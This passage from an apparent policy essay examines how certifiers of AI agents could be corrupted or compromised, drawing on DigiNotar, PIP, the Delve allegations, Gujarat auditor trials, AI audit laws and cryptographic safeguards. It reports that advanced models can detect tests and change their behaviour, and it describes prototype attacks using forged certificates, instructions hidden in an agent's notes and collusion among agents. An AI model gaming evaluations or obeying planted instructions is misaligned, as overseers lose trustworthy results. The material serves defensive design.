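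Readers of the list then searched the logs for more. Within about a day they found a Fina certificate for an address belonging to Oracle, several for addresses on private networks, and others with malformed names. How serious these are is unclear, because nobody on the list had checked every case with the owners, but they make a single typing error a less convincing explanation.

No theft, bribe or trick is known in this case, so as far as anyone can show, it isn't certifier compromise. But a relying party couldn't have told it from a compromise at the time, because it would have seen a correctly signed certificate for an address whose owner had never asked for one, as in the DigiNotar attack.

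### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. European law required an independent inspector, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design documents and quality-control system, both of which described the approved gel. Its staff visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to the police that employees hid the evidence before inspections.

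The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. It took the product off the market at once, and PIP collapsed. But withdrawing a certificate did not help the hundreds of thousands of women around the world who already had PIP implants. In December 2011 the French government advised about 30,000 women in France to have theirs removed. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

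Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an inspector in this role has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine business records. But it must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

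The duty that the court described gives little protection against a manufacturer that hides its purchases well, because an inspector has to look harder only when it sees a warning sign. The argument for the narrower duty is that an inspector certifies a quality system for a limited fee and can't investigate every factory. That is fair to the inspector, but patients had reason to think that somebody had checked what was in the implants. In April 2017 the EU adopted new medical device rules that require unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples.

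French courts took longer and reached a different result. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always maintained that it was a victim of PIP's fraud. It could have been both a victim and negligent, since a competent inspector might have caught the fraud.

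Schmitt's suggestion also works quite well for AI agents. A manufacturer that submits a strong model for the certifier's trial and runs a cheaper one on the marketplace still has to pay a supplier for computing. If its bills show a few hundred dollars a month for a model that would cost thousands at the same volume, the certifier has found the swap without retesting the agent. The bills are also harder to fake than the manufacturer's own logs, because the supplier has a copy.

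### The allegations against Delve

DigiNotar and TÜV Rheinland were targets of fraud by others. Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain security certifications, has itself been accused over reports that allegedly were not based on a real examination. Delve denies the accusations, which come mainly from anonymous writers who say they were its customers.

Most of Delve's business involves SOC 2, a security report that American companies commonly request from their software suppliers. An independent accounting firm, not Delve, examines the supplier's security and signs the report. Delve sells software that is supposed to collect the evidence, and it promises to cut months of work to days using AI. In 2025 it raised $32 million in a round led by the investment firm Insight Partners, at a valuation of about $300 million.

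In December 2025, according to its accusers, a few hundred of Delve's customers received an email saying that the company had left confidential audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Some of these customers shared what they knew with each other and published their findings in March 2026 under the name DeepDelver. DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence, and that the audit firms signed without checking. The group also says that more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went through one of two such firms, which Delve presented as American but which worked mainly from India.

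The authors' most specific claims are about their own Delve account. They say the software supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, three ready-made security incidents for practice, and the same ten business risks it gave every customer. They say their public security page was complete before they had done any work, and that it mentioned a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) that never took place. They also say the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. If so, the entire fee would equal $30 per hour of testing, before any other costs.

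The leaked reports got more attention than any other evidence. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) reports the accusers' claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had almost the same text, with only the customer's name, logo and signature changed. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) adds that the matching text included the same grammatical mistakes, and describes the leaked documents as drafts.

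Delve replied that it is an automation platform and does not issue compliance reports, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. It said that it gives customers templates rather than ready-made evidence and lets them choose their own auditor. It also said that the accusations contain many inaccuracies and that it was investigating any leak. DeepDelver answered that Delve was shifting the blame to its customers and hadn't addressed several of the charges, including those about the auditors in India.

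Identical wording doesn't prove that nobody did an audit. Auditors who test the same controls at similar small companies will describe their work in similar words, and software that fills in templates will copy a grammatical mistake 493 times. These reports were also drafts, which may contain a standard conclusion that the auditor changes or confirms later. Final reports would be much more damaging if they contained conclusions written before the auditor had the evidence, or described tests that never took place. The auditors' working papers could settle this, because an auditor who did the work should have notes, samples and correspondence for each customer.

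The accusers admit they adopted security policies they knew to be inaccurate because they didn't have time to rewrite them. This admission makes their account more credible in one respect, since few people invent something so embarrassing. But it also means some of the false statements came from customers who knew they were false and wanted a quick certificate. If an auditor relied honestly on those statements, the case would be closer to PIP than to bribery.

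An arrangement of this kind could give an auditor a financial reason to pass companies even without a bribe. If most of its clients come through a single platform, and the platform would send them elsewhere after a failed audit, the auditor risks losing most of its business. The accusers' statements don't make clear whether the auditors named in the allegations depended on Delve to that extent, since an auditor could handle a large share of Delve's customers and still get most of its clients elsewhere.

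Delve stopped offering demonstrations on its website in March, and Insight Partners removed an article that had praised the company. Blasting News reads this as a sign that investors were distancing themselves, but accused companies often go quiet whether or not the accusations are true.

Reports already issued are a separate problem because SOC 2 has no equivalent of the status check that browsers make for certificates. If an auditor withdrew a report, people who received it last year might never hear of it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises them to ask who did the audit, which systems it covered and when the tests took place. It also suggests that a finding of no incidents across dozens or hundreds of companies should make readers curious. That is sensible, but a small company can easily go a few months without an incident, and a reader who sees only one report can't notice the pattern.

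### How many cases remain unknown

Mondaq suspects the practices alleged against Delve are unusual but says there is no way to tell how widespread they are. The number of known cases doesn't help much. Four known cases would imply about eight compromised certifiers in total if outsiders discover half of them, but about 200 if outsiders discover 2%.

The discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical. Chrome detected the false Google certificate because Google had added a check for its own sites. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could recognise false DigiNotar certificates only by conspicuous names such as Google or the CIA, so they would have missed one for an obscure company. They also found eight serial numbers that they couldn't match to any certificate. The status server had received between 1 and 231 requests for each. Those requests could have come from the intruder's tests, or from smaller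 attacks whose victims never learned of them.

Searching public logs can turn up some of the missing cases, as the readers of Zhang's message showed, but only where the false credential is visibly wrong. A fabricated audit report or a swapped agent can look genuine. To estimate how common those are, someone would have to pick credentials at random and repeat the examinations, including those by certifiers nobody suspects. If 300 such checks found no false credential, the true rate would probably be below 1%, provided that the second examiner could recognise a false one and had no reason to overlook it.

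## Field studies of who pays the auditor, and what AI audit laws require

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran random repeat examinations of this kind on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and found that the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They also tested a remedy over two years by changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

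### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. An audit team visits each highly polluting factory in three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The written rules seemed strict. Teams needed a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

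Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories also paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of the plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay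 depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of these plants, and readings above it at only 7%. The colleges found 19% of the plants in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

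Under the new system, the excess of "compliant" readings across all pollutants fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with the 14% that the colleges found there.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. They reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors. This comparison is less certain when it also accounts for the colleges' readings, because far fewer plants had those.

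About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because accurate reports mattered most to plants that could expect punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

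The size of the pollution effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings are real, because the same plants had bad records and other samples taken there were also very dirty. Their argument seems reasonable, but the dependence on a few plants makes the effect on pollution less certain than the effect on reporting.

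### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to separate the effects. They also expected some of the changes to fail alone. For example, a factory that still chose its auditor could keep looking for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the fee. An auditor whom nobody checked could keep the higher fee, or share it with the factory, and still invent numbers.

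Some indirect evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all these plants at once, so anything else that changed for them at the same time could have caused the jump.

The back-checks probably mattered too. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms with a recently checked client there became more accurate at other plants under that system. At plants under the new system, where auditors already expected checks, a recent check made no difference. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Even so, back-checks could deter fabrication, because an auditor who invents results for ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance that the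 colleges will visit at least one of them.

Higher pay alone seems a less convincing explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An average auditor who stopped making up readings therefore earned less per audit, at least before the bonus. This makes the trial a poor test of Strausz's theory that a certifier with large future profits will stay honest. The higher fee did make an honest audit affordable, which the market price had not.

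A certification scheme that copies only the back-checks, because they are the easiest part to add, may not get the same 80% reduction.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied how the number of nearby competitors affects vehicle inspectors in New York State, a factor the Gujarat trial did not vary. Private garages there test whether a car's emission controls work. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing their cars. The later repair work is worth far more than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

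The researchers analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After they accounted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to roughly one in every 80 failures. It implies at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

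A change in the testing rules provides the strongest evidence that innocent differences, such as better-maintained cars, don't explain the higher pass rates in crowded areas. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could be tested with two internal self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made their results harder to manipulate. Competition raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. It also had no such effect at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose.

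New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages. On the study's figures, they became more lenient than established garages only when they had more than four rivals within 0.2 miles. A new AI certifier may likewise start out strict and loosen its standards when clients have several others to choose from.

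Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition causes leniency, because garages choose where to open. They also had no second test of the same cars, so they inferred false reports from a pattern in the pass rates, whereas the Gujarat researchers measured them directly. The pattern is hard to explain in any other way, but researchers can't use it to identify a particular dishonest garage.

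New York supervised its garages fairly actively. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for each garage, and suspended 109 licences and revoked 66. These numbers don't show how much worse the cheating would have been without supervision, but garages evidently still felt pressure to pass cars.

The two studies also suggest that controlling the price isn't enough to keep auditors honest. Gujarat let auditors set their own fees, and competition pushed the fees below the cost of an honest audit. New York fixed the fee, and garages seem to have competed through leniency instead. In both places, clients could switch to a different auditor or garage.

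### Applying the results to AI audits

An AI certifier whose clients choose it and can leave it has much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors had under the old system. The measurement methods used in Gujarat are harder to apply to AI. Colleges there could repeat a reading at the same outlet by a standard procedure and compare it with a legal limit, but evaluation methods for AI were still at an early stage when Cihon and colleagues reviewed them in 2021, especially for fairness, safety and security.

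Noise alone makes back-checks slower to expose a dishonest certifier. If honest trials of the purchasing agent vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two honest trials has a standard deviation of about 7. A second examiner would easily catch a wholly invented score, but a certifier that added 5 points to every score would look normal after a single back-check. The average difference would stand out only after about eight back-checks. If 20% of credentials are back-checked, that requires 40 credentials, which a certifier with eight clients and annual renewals would take five years to issue.

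AI systems also change between examinations. If a second examiner gets a different score ten days later, the certifier can attribute the difference to a model update. The developer could keep a frozen copy for back-checks, but then the second examiner would be testing a version that may no longer be in use.

A larger problem is that an accurate score can still be a poor guide to how a system behaves in use. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations examine a model in controlled conditions, while its effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision. It also notes that advanced models can increasingly detect a test and change their behaviour. It reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, has concluded that testing a model's abilities before release is no longer enough to hold its developer to account.

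According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Volkswagen installed devices that could guess when a car was in a laboratory test and make it behave differently. A second laboratory using the same test would have confirmed the false result. Factories in Gujarat could also prepare for their audits, because they knew the dates and could run their pollution controls harder on those days, but the colleges came unannounced. A back-check on an AI agent therefore needs to include its ordinary work, where the agent is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

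The accuracy bonus is riskier for AI than it was in Gujarat, where it worked because almost everybody accepted the colleges' readings as a fair standard. If an AI auditor's pay depends on agreeing with a second examiner, the auditor has a reason to stick to conventional tests. An auditor who finds a serious fault that the second examiner didn't look for could lose money by reporting it. Paying for documented faults that others can reproduce might avoid this, though it could encourage auditors to report trivial ones.

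Random assignment also has a drawback when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year in such cases. An AI auditor may need weeks to understand an agent's tools and permissions, so changing auditors every quarter would waste much of that work. But a longer assignment gives the auditor and the client more time to collude, which makes back-checks more important.

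### What the AI rules require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on outside assessment. Providers show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself. This removes the risk of a corrupt auditor, but it also means that no one independent examines the system. The purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

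Some biometric systems, including some for remote identification, need an outside certifier, which the Act calls a notified body, if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body too. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it inspected PIP.

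A provider that needs a notified body can generally choose any that is qualified for the work, and it pays the fee. The Gujarat trial removed the client's freedom to choose. The Act requires the notified body to be independent of the provider and to run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A national authority approves and monitors notified bodies, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their approval. Public authorities can also investigate systems already on the market. But the Act doesn't require anyone to repeat a random share of a notified body's assessments.

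The Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. If such a system needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The provider therefore can't choose its assessor, which removes the commercial pressure, but other parts of government might pressure the authority instead.

| System | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who checks the examiner | How the examiner loses approval |
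|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator, with little scrutiny in practice | The regulator can strike it off for false reports |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, by random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20% of readings | The same rule, plus lower pay for inaccuracy in the second year |
| New York vehicle tests | The car owner | The car owner, at a fixed price | The state, through open and undercover audits | The state suspends or revokes its licence |
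| EU AI Act, notified bodies | The provider, with the exception for public authorities | The provider | A national authority | The authority suspends or withdraws its approval |

These EU rules aren't fully in force yet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give August 2026 as the start of the monitoring duties for high-risk systems, but amendments have since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

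California's SB 813, in its 2025 text, would rely more heavily on private certifiers. The state's attorney general would approve organisations to certify AI models and applications, and a developer sued over an injury could cite the certificate in its defence. This would make a false certificate more valuable too. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval if it lost its independence from the industry, repeatedly departed from its own plan, or failed to keep up with the technology.

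A certifier could also lose its approval if a system it certified caused significant harm. This rule would apply even when nobody could prove that the certifier had cheated, which is useful because certifiers can easily blame others. But it would also punish some honest certifiers for bad luck, which weakens the deterrent against bribery.

The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California measure, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before doing audits the measure covers, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A public register makes it harder for an auditor to disappear after a scandal and return under another name. But complaints are a weak substitute for back-checks, because an auditor and a satisfied client have no reason to complain about each other.

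The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the heads of six technology companies signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor may well find problems that a company's own staff would miss or play down. But a company can abandon the accord without breaking the law, so an auditor who reports problems has much less power than a Gujarat auditor whose report could lead to a factory's closure.

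### Expertise, speed and the risk of capture

The case for private certifiers starts with a lack of expertise among the people who rely on AI systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small and covered one profession, but venture capitalists are paid to judge technology companies, so most marketplaces and buyers are unlikely to do better.

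Developers could publish more about their systems instead of relying on a certifier, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a company that documents its weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a company that says little avoids those risks. A certifier can examine confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion, which protects honest developers but also hides the evidence from anyone who wants to check the certifier.

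Private schemes can start quickly. Companies already hold AIUC's certificates, while the EU's rules for high-risk AI are still more than a year away. Certification also has a respectable record in some industries. Cihon and colleagues cite studies in which companies certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, were more likely to have the required practices, and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. Those studies found correlations, so some certified companies may have been better run to begin with.

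Government examiners wouldn't clearly do better than private auditors. Gujarat turned to private auditors because people thought public inspection had failed, and a small agency may struggle to hire people who can test advanced AI. The allegations against Delve suggest that private firms can fail too, but they don't show that a public office would have done better.

The risk of capture comes mainly from the client's power to choose its auditor. The Gujarat trial reduced false reporting while keeping private auditors, and that measured result is a better reason for optimism than a certifier's promise to be independent.

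AI certification could adopt the same arrangement without building a public testing agency. A marketplace, an insurer or a regulator could collect fees into a common fund, assign certifiers at random from an approved list, and pay a different group to repeat some examinations. If a repeat costs as much as the original, repeating 20% of examinations adds about a fifth to the cost of examining, which is modest for a credential that lets an agent spend a hundred times as much without approval.

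Such a fund would be much harder to run in a voluntary market. Cihon and colleagues warn that qualified applicants may stay away if an assessment is too burdensome, and random assignment with unannounced checks would burden even an honest developer. The Gujarat factories could not switch to a more lenient scheme, because the audit was compulsory and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a typical year. An AI developer facing a strict certification scheme could buy a badge from another scheme, unless the marketplaces and insurers that rely on these badges refuse to accept it.

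## Security tests of certificates, signing keys and cryptographic audits

Random assignment and back-checks can keep a certifier honest, but they can't stop a thief who has its signing key. Engineers have several technical protections against that, and some have recently built and tested versions for AI agents. The designers ran the prototype tests described here on their own systems.

### What a signature proves

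A valid signature shows which key signed a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. The first threat listed in W3C's *Threat Model for Decentralized Credentials* (2026) is "verifiability confused with truth". A marketplace makes this mistake if it treats a valid signature on the statement "fit to spend up to $10,000 per order" as evidence that an AI agent is fit to do so.

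Even the two things a signature does prove depend on details outside the mathematics. A relying party needs a reliable list of public keys to find out whose key made a signature. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built a system in which named people sign permission to restart an AI agent that has halted. In one test he put a wrong public key next to a signer's name, and the software rejected all 1,000 of her genuine signatures. That error was harmless, but if the wrong key had belonged to an attacker, the attacker's signatures would have passed as hers. The test didn't include that case.

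A signature reveals changes only to the data that was signed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a prototype that stores a certificate's expiry date next to the signed data instead of inside it, so someone able to alter the certificate could extend its life without invalidating the signature. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge the flaw, and it is easy to fix.

A signature also doesn't show that a message is new. Fernandez submitted the same signed record 1,000 times within the five minutes that it counted as fresh, and the software accepted every copy. After he changed the software to store the identifiers it had already received, it accepted only the first copy.

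### Attacks on the certifier

W3C's threat model covers credentials for people, especially those that governments issue. It is a working draft from a W3C group, and W3C hasn't endorsed it. Certifiers of AI agents would use much the same mechanisms, so many of the threats would apply to them too. The table applies these threats to the purchasing agent, using W3C's names for them.

| Threat | What could go wrong with the purchasing agent's credential | What would help |
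|---|---|---|
| Stored data compromise | A thief copies the certifier's signing key | Threshold issuance, transparency log |
| Spoofing | Someone poses as the certifier, or as the manufacturer when applying | Reliable list of keys, identity checks |
| Insufficient authentication or authorization | One junior employee can sign a credential alone | Threshold issuance |
| Misattribution | One agent's test result ends up in another agent's credential | Binding to the exact model and tools |
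| Tampering | Someone alters the score before signing, or the revocation record afterwards | Signed records, transparency log |
| Expansion of authority | The signing software issues a kind of credential that the certifier never approved | Limits on what each certifier may sign |
| Over-trust in existing relationships | The certifier skips checks for an old client | Back-checks |
| Remote invalidation | An attacker revokes a genuine credential | A second approval for revocation, a right of appeal |

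Most discussions of certifier compromise are about false credentials, so remote invalidation is easy to overlook. W3C is concerned that a government could cancel somebody's papers to control them. A rival could do similar damage to a manufacturer by getting the credential of the manufacturer's agent revoked on the morning of a large order. Requiring several signatures for a revocation would make this harder, but would also slow down an honest certifier that has just found a dangerous agent.

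The list has no separate entry for bribery. A bribed certifier signs a false statement with its own key, following its own procedure, so most checks on keys and software find nothing wrong.

CADE's *W3C publishes first draft of Verifiable Credential Forgery Defense specification* (2026) reports a W3C proposal from June that uses indexed cryptographic "witnesses" to expose credentials forged with a stolen key. These forgeries would pass an ordinary signature check. The proposal is a first draft, so certifiers can't yet depend on it.

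### Name constraints

A name constraint limits the names a certifier may vouch for. The relying party rejects any credential for a name outside that range, even if the signature is valid. The intruder who breached DigiNotar could create a working certificate for google.com because browsers accepted DigiNotar's certificates for any website. If browsers had accepted DigiNotar's certificates only for addresses ending in .nl, they would have rejected the google.com certificate, although the intruder could still have impersonated Dutch sites.

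Nguyen and Husain tested a name constraint in a simulated federation of eight organisations, modelled on universities. Each organisation runs a certifier for its own five agents, with no authority above the eight. The security tests used two of the organisations. In the relevant attack, one organisation's certifier issues a certificate for an agent of the other organisation, and the attacker uses that certificate to request a private record.

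Every attack was tried three times in each of five wordings on each of five language models, making 75 trials. Technical errors ruled out three trials of this attack without defences, leaving 72. The attack was unsuccessful in 54 of those (75%) because the language models refused the request, even though nothing was checking the certificate. With the name constraint in place, the attack failed every time.

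The perfect result is unsurprising because the constraint is code that compares two names. It gives the same answer however the attacker words the request, so running it dozens of times adds little to running it once. The 75% figure is much less reliable because all five models were small or old by late 2026, and refusals varied widely between them. Two models never stopped a different attack, which hid instructions in an agent's notes, while another model stopped it 93% of the time.

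The scoring wasn't fully independent either, because four of the five language models that judged the trials were also among the models under test. Scores for attacks that the system didn't address moved by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The 25-point gain from the name constraint falls within that range, so it would be weak evidence if it didn't have such a simple explanation.

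With a name constraint, a thief who steals one organisation's key can still create false certificates for that organisation's agents, but no longer for those of the other seven. The other organisations then have to revoke their trust in the compromised one. Nguyen and Husain didn't measure how long that would take.

The system also cannot directly prevent collusion among agents that all have valid certificates. In the collusion test, a single request combined a student's financial-aid data with grades held by another office. The attack failed in 31% of trials with no defences and 32% with all of them. A legitimate task that needs both offices looks the same, so the system lets the request through and records a warning for later review.

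This form of constraint suits an organisation that vouches for its own agents. An independent certifier vouches for other companies' agents, so it would make more sense to limit the claims it can sign. A W3C threat model for "recognized entities" describes an accreditation authority that signs a statement of which issuers it recognises and for which actions. The relying party checks that statement together with the credential. An accreditor could recognise a certifier only for purchasing agents with spending limits up to $10,000. A thief with the certifier's key then couldn't approve a medical agent or a limit of $1 million, but the accreditor's key would become the most valuable one to steal.

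### Threshold issuance

Under threshold issuance, a credential is valid only if at least k of n certifiers have signed it. Suppose a marketplace trusts three certifiers, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its key. If the marketplace accepts a credential from any one of them, as most trusted lists allow, an attacker has a 14% chance of being able to get a false credential accepted during the year. Requiring two signatures out of three reduces this to 0.7%, and requiring all three reduces it to about 0.01%. These figures assume the certifiers fail independently, which they won't if they share software or rely on the same examination.

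Requiring more certifiers to sign makes genuine credentials harder to obtain. If each of three certifiers is unavailable 5% of the time, an applicant can get at least two signatures 99% of the time, but all three only 86% of the time. The applicant may also have to pay for three examinations.

A threshold also makes bribery more expensive. If each certifier breaks even at a bribe of $50,000, as in the earlier example, a manufacturer that needs two would have to pay at least $100,000. Each additional person who knows about the bribes might also report them.

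Fernandez tested the rule with three signers, Alice, Bob and Carol, in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each. The software accepted every record that had enough genuine signatures and rejected every record that had too few. In the two scenarios closest to a real attack, the rule required two signatures and the attacker controlled Alice's key. The attacker added a forged signature from Bob in one scenario and tried to have Alice counted twice in the other. The software rejected all 2,000 attempts.

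The experiment was about permission to restart halted agents, but software that counts signatures on a credential would work the same way. The experiment shows that the software counts correctly, but it can't show whether two signers might sign together for a bribe, or whether one signs whatever the other sends. A second signature is useful only if the second signer has examined the agent or at least checked the first signer's evidence, and the software can't detect whether either has happened.

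Different people can also sign different parts of the work. Saramago, Jehl and colleagues (2021), in *A Tree-based Construction for Verifiable Diplomas with Issuer Transparency*, argue that having several officials sign every document takes too much administrative effort. Their system builds a university diploma from separate credentials, such as course grades. The responsible staff sign each credential when they issue it, and a blockchain records the date. Nobody can backdate a grade, so someone who wants a false degree must corrupt many officials over several years.

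The certifier of the purchasing agent could divide its work in the same way. One employee would confirm the purchase logs each month, another would run the trial, and a third would check the agent's tools. A credential whose parts all appeared in a single afternoon would look suspicious. But the protection is weaker than for a diploma, because a student needs dozens of grades, while the manufacturer may need help with only one difficult trial. Saramago and colleagues also rely on an accreditation agency to judge whether an issuer's procedure is sound.

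### Transparency logs

A transparency log can make false credentials visible, though it can't prevent them. The certifier must enter every credential in a public record, and relying parties refuse any credential that isn't there. A thief with the signing key must then publish a forged credential before using it.

These logs usually store entries in a hash tree. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of data. The log's operator computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. Changing or removing any old entry would change that final hash. The operator can prove that a credential is in a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes, so the check is quick.

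A dishonest operator could show the marketplace a version of the log that contains a false credential and show everyone else a version without it. Readers can detect this only if someone compares the final hashes they have received.

Google engineers developed public logs for website certificates after the DigiNotar break-in and published a specification in 2013. From the start of 2015, Google's Chrome browser required logging for certificates issued after the most thorough identity checks. In September of that year, the logs showed that the American certifier Symantec had created a certificate for google.com during internal testing, without Google's request. Chrome extended the requirement to all newly issued public website certificates in 2018.

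A public record is useful only if somebody reads it and can recognise an entry that shouldn't be there. Google caught Symantec's certificate because it was looking for certificates in its own name. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were also in public logs, but no outsider reported them for a year and a half.

AI credentials are harder to monitor than website certificates because the holder of a false credential may benefit from it. A website's owner is normally the victim of a false certificate and has every reason to report it, whereas a manufacturer that bribed its certifier asked for the false credential. The manufacturer might complain if someone else obtained a credential in its name, but marketplaces, insurers, rival certifiers or researchers would have to search for purchased credentials.

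Those readers would also need more than a name and a date in each entry, which could include the agent's score, the test version and the dates of the examination. They could then notice a certifier that never fails anyone, or one that finishes a four-week examination in an afternoon. The alleged similarity of hundreds of Delve reports became visible only when somebody could compare them. But publishing every examination's details would reveal business secrets, and a careful cheat would make each entry look ordinary.

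The agent prototypes have simpler logs, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, the software detected changes to any recorded field, but it couldn't detect the deletion of the latest entries because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Someone with the organisation's signing key, including a thief, could also rewrite the entire log.

Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in 500 trials, and the software caught every attempt. However, its check uses a secret key, and anyone who has the key to check the log can also forge entries. Neither prototype therefore lets outsiders trust the record without trusting its owner. Both papers suggest anchoring the log outside the organisation, which would solve much of this problem.

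### Binding the credential to what was examined

A genuine credential becomes misleading if the manufacturer changes the agent after the examination. The manufacturer can swap in a cheaper model, add a tool or rewrite the agent's instructions without changing its name or key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the usual published description of a model, provides no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

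*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) binds a certificate to the agent's model and to a hash of its complete list of tools and permissions. Whenever the agent requests access, the relying party recomputes the hash and refuses if it differs from the one in the certificate. The hash doesn't include conversations or user preferences, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate. If an agent certified to write and test code later adds a web browser from a plug-in store, the hash changes and somebody must approve the agent again.

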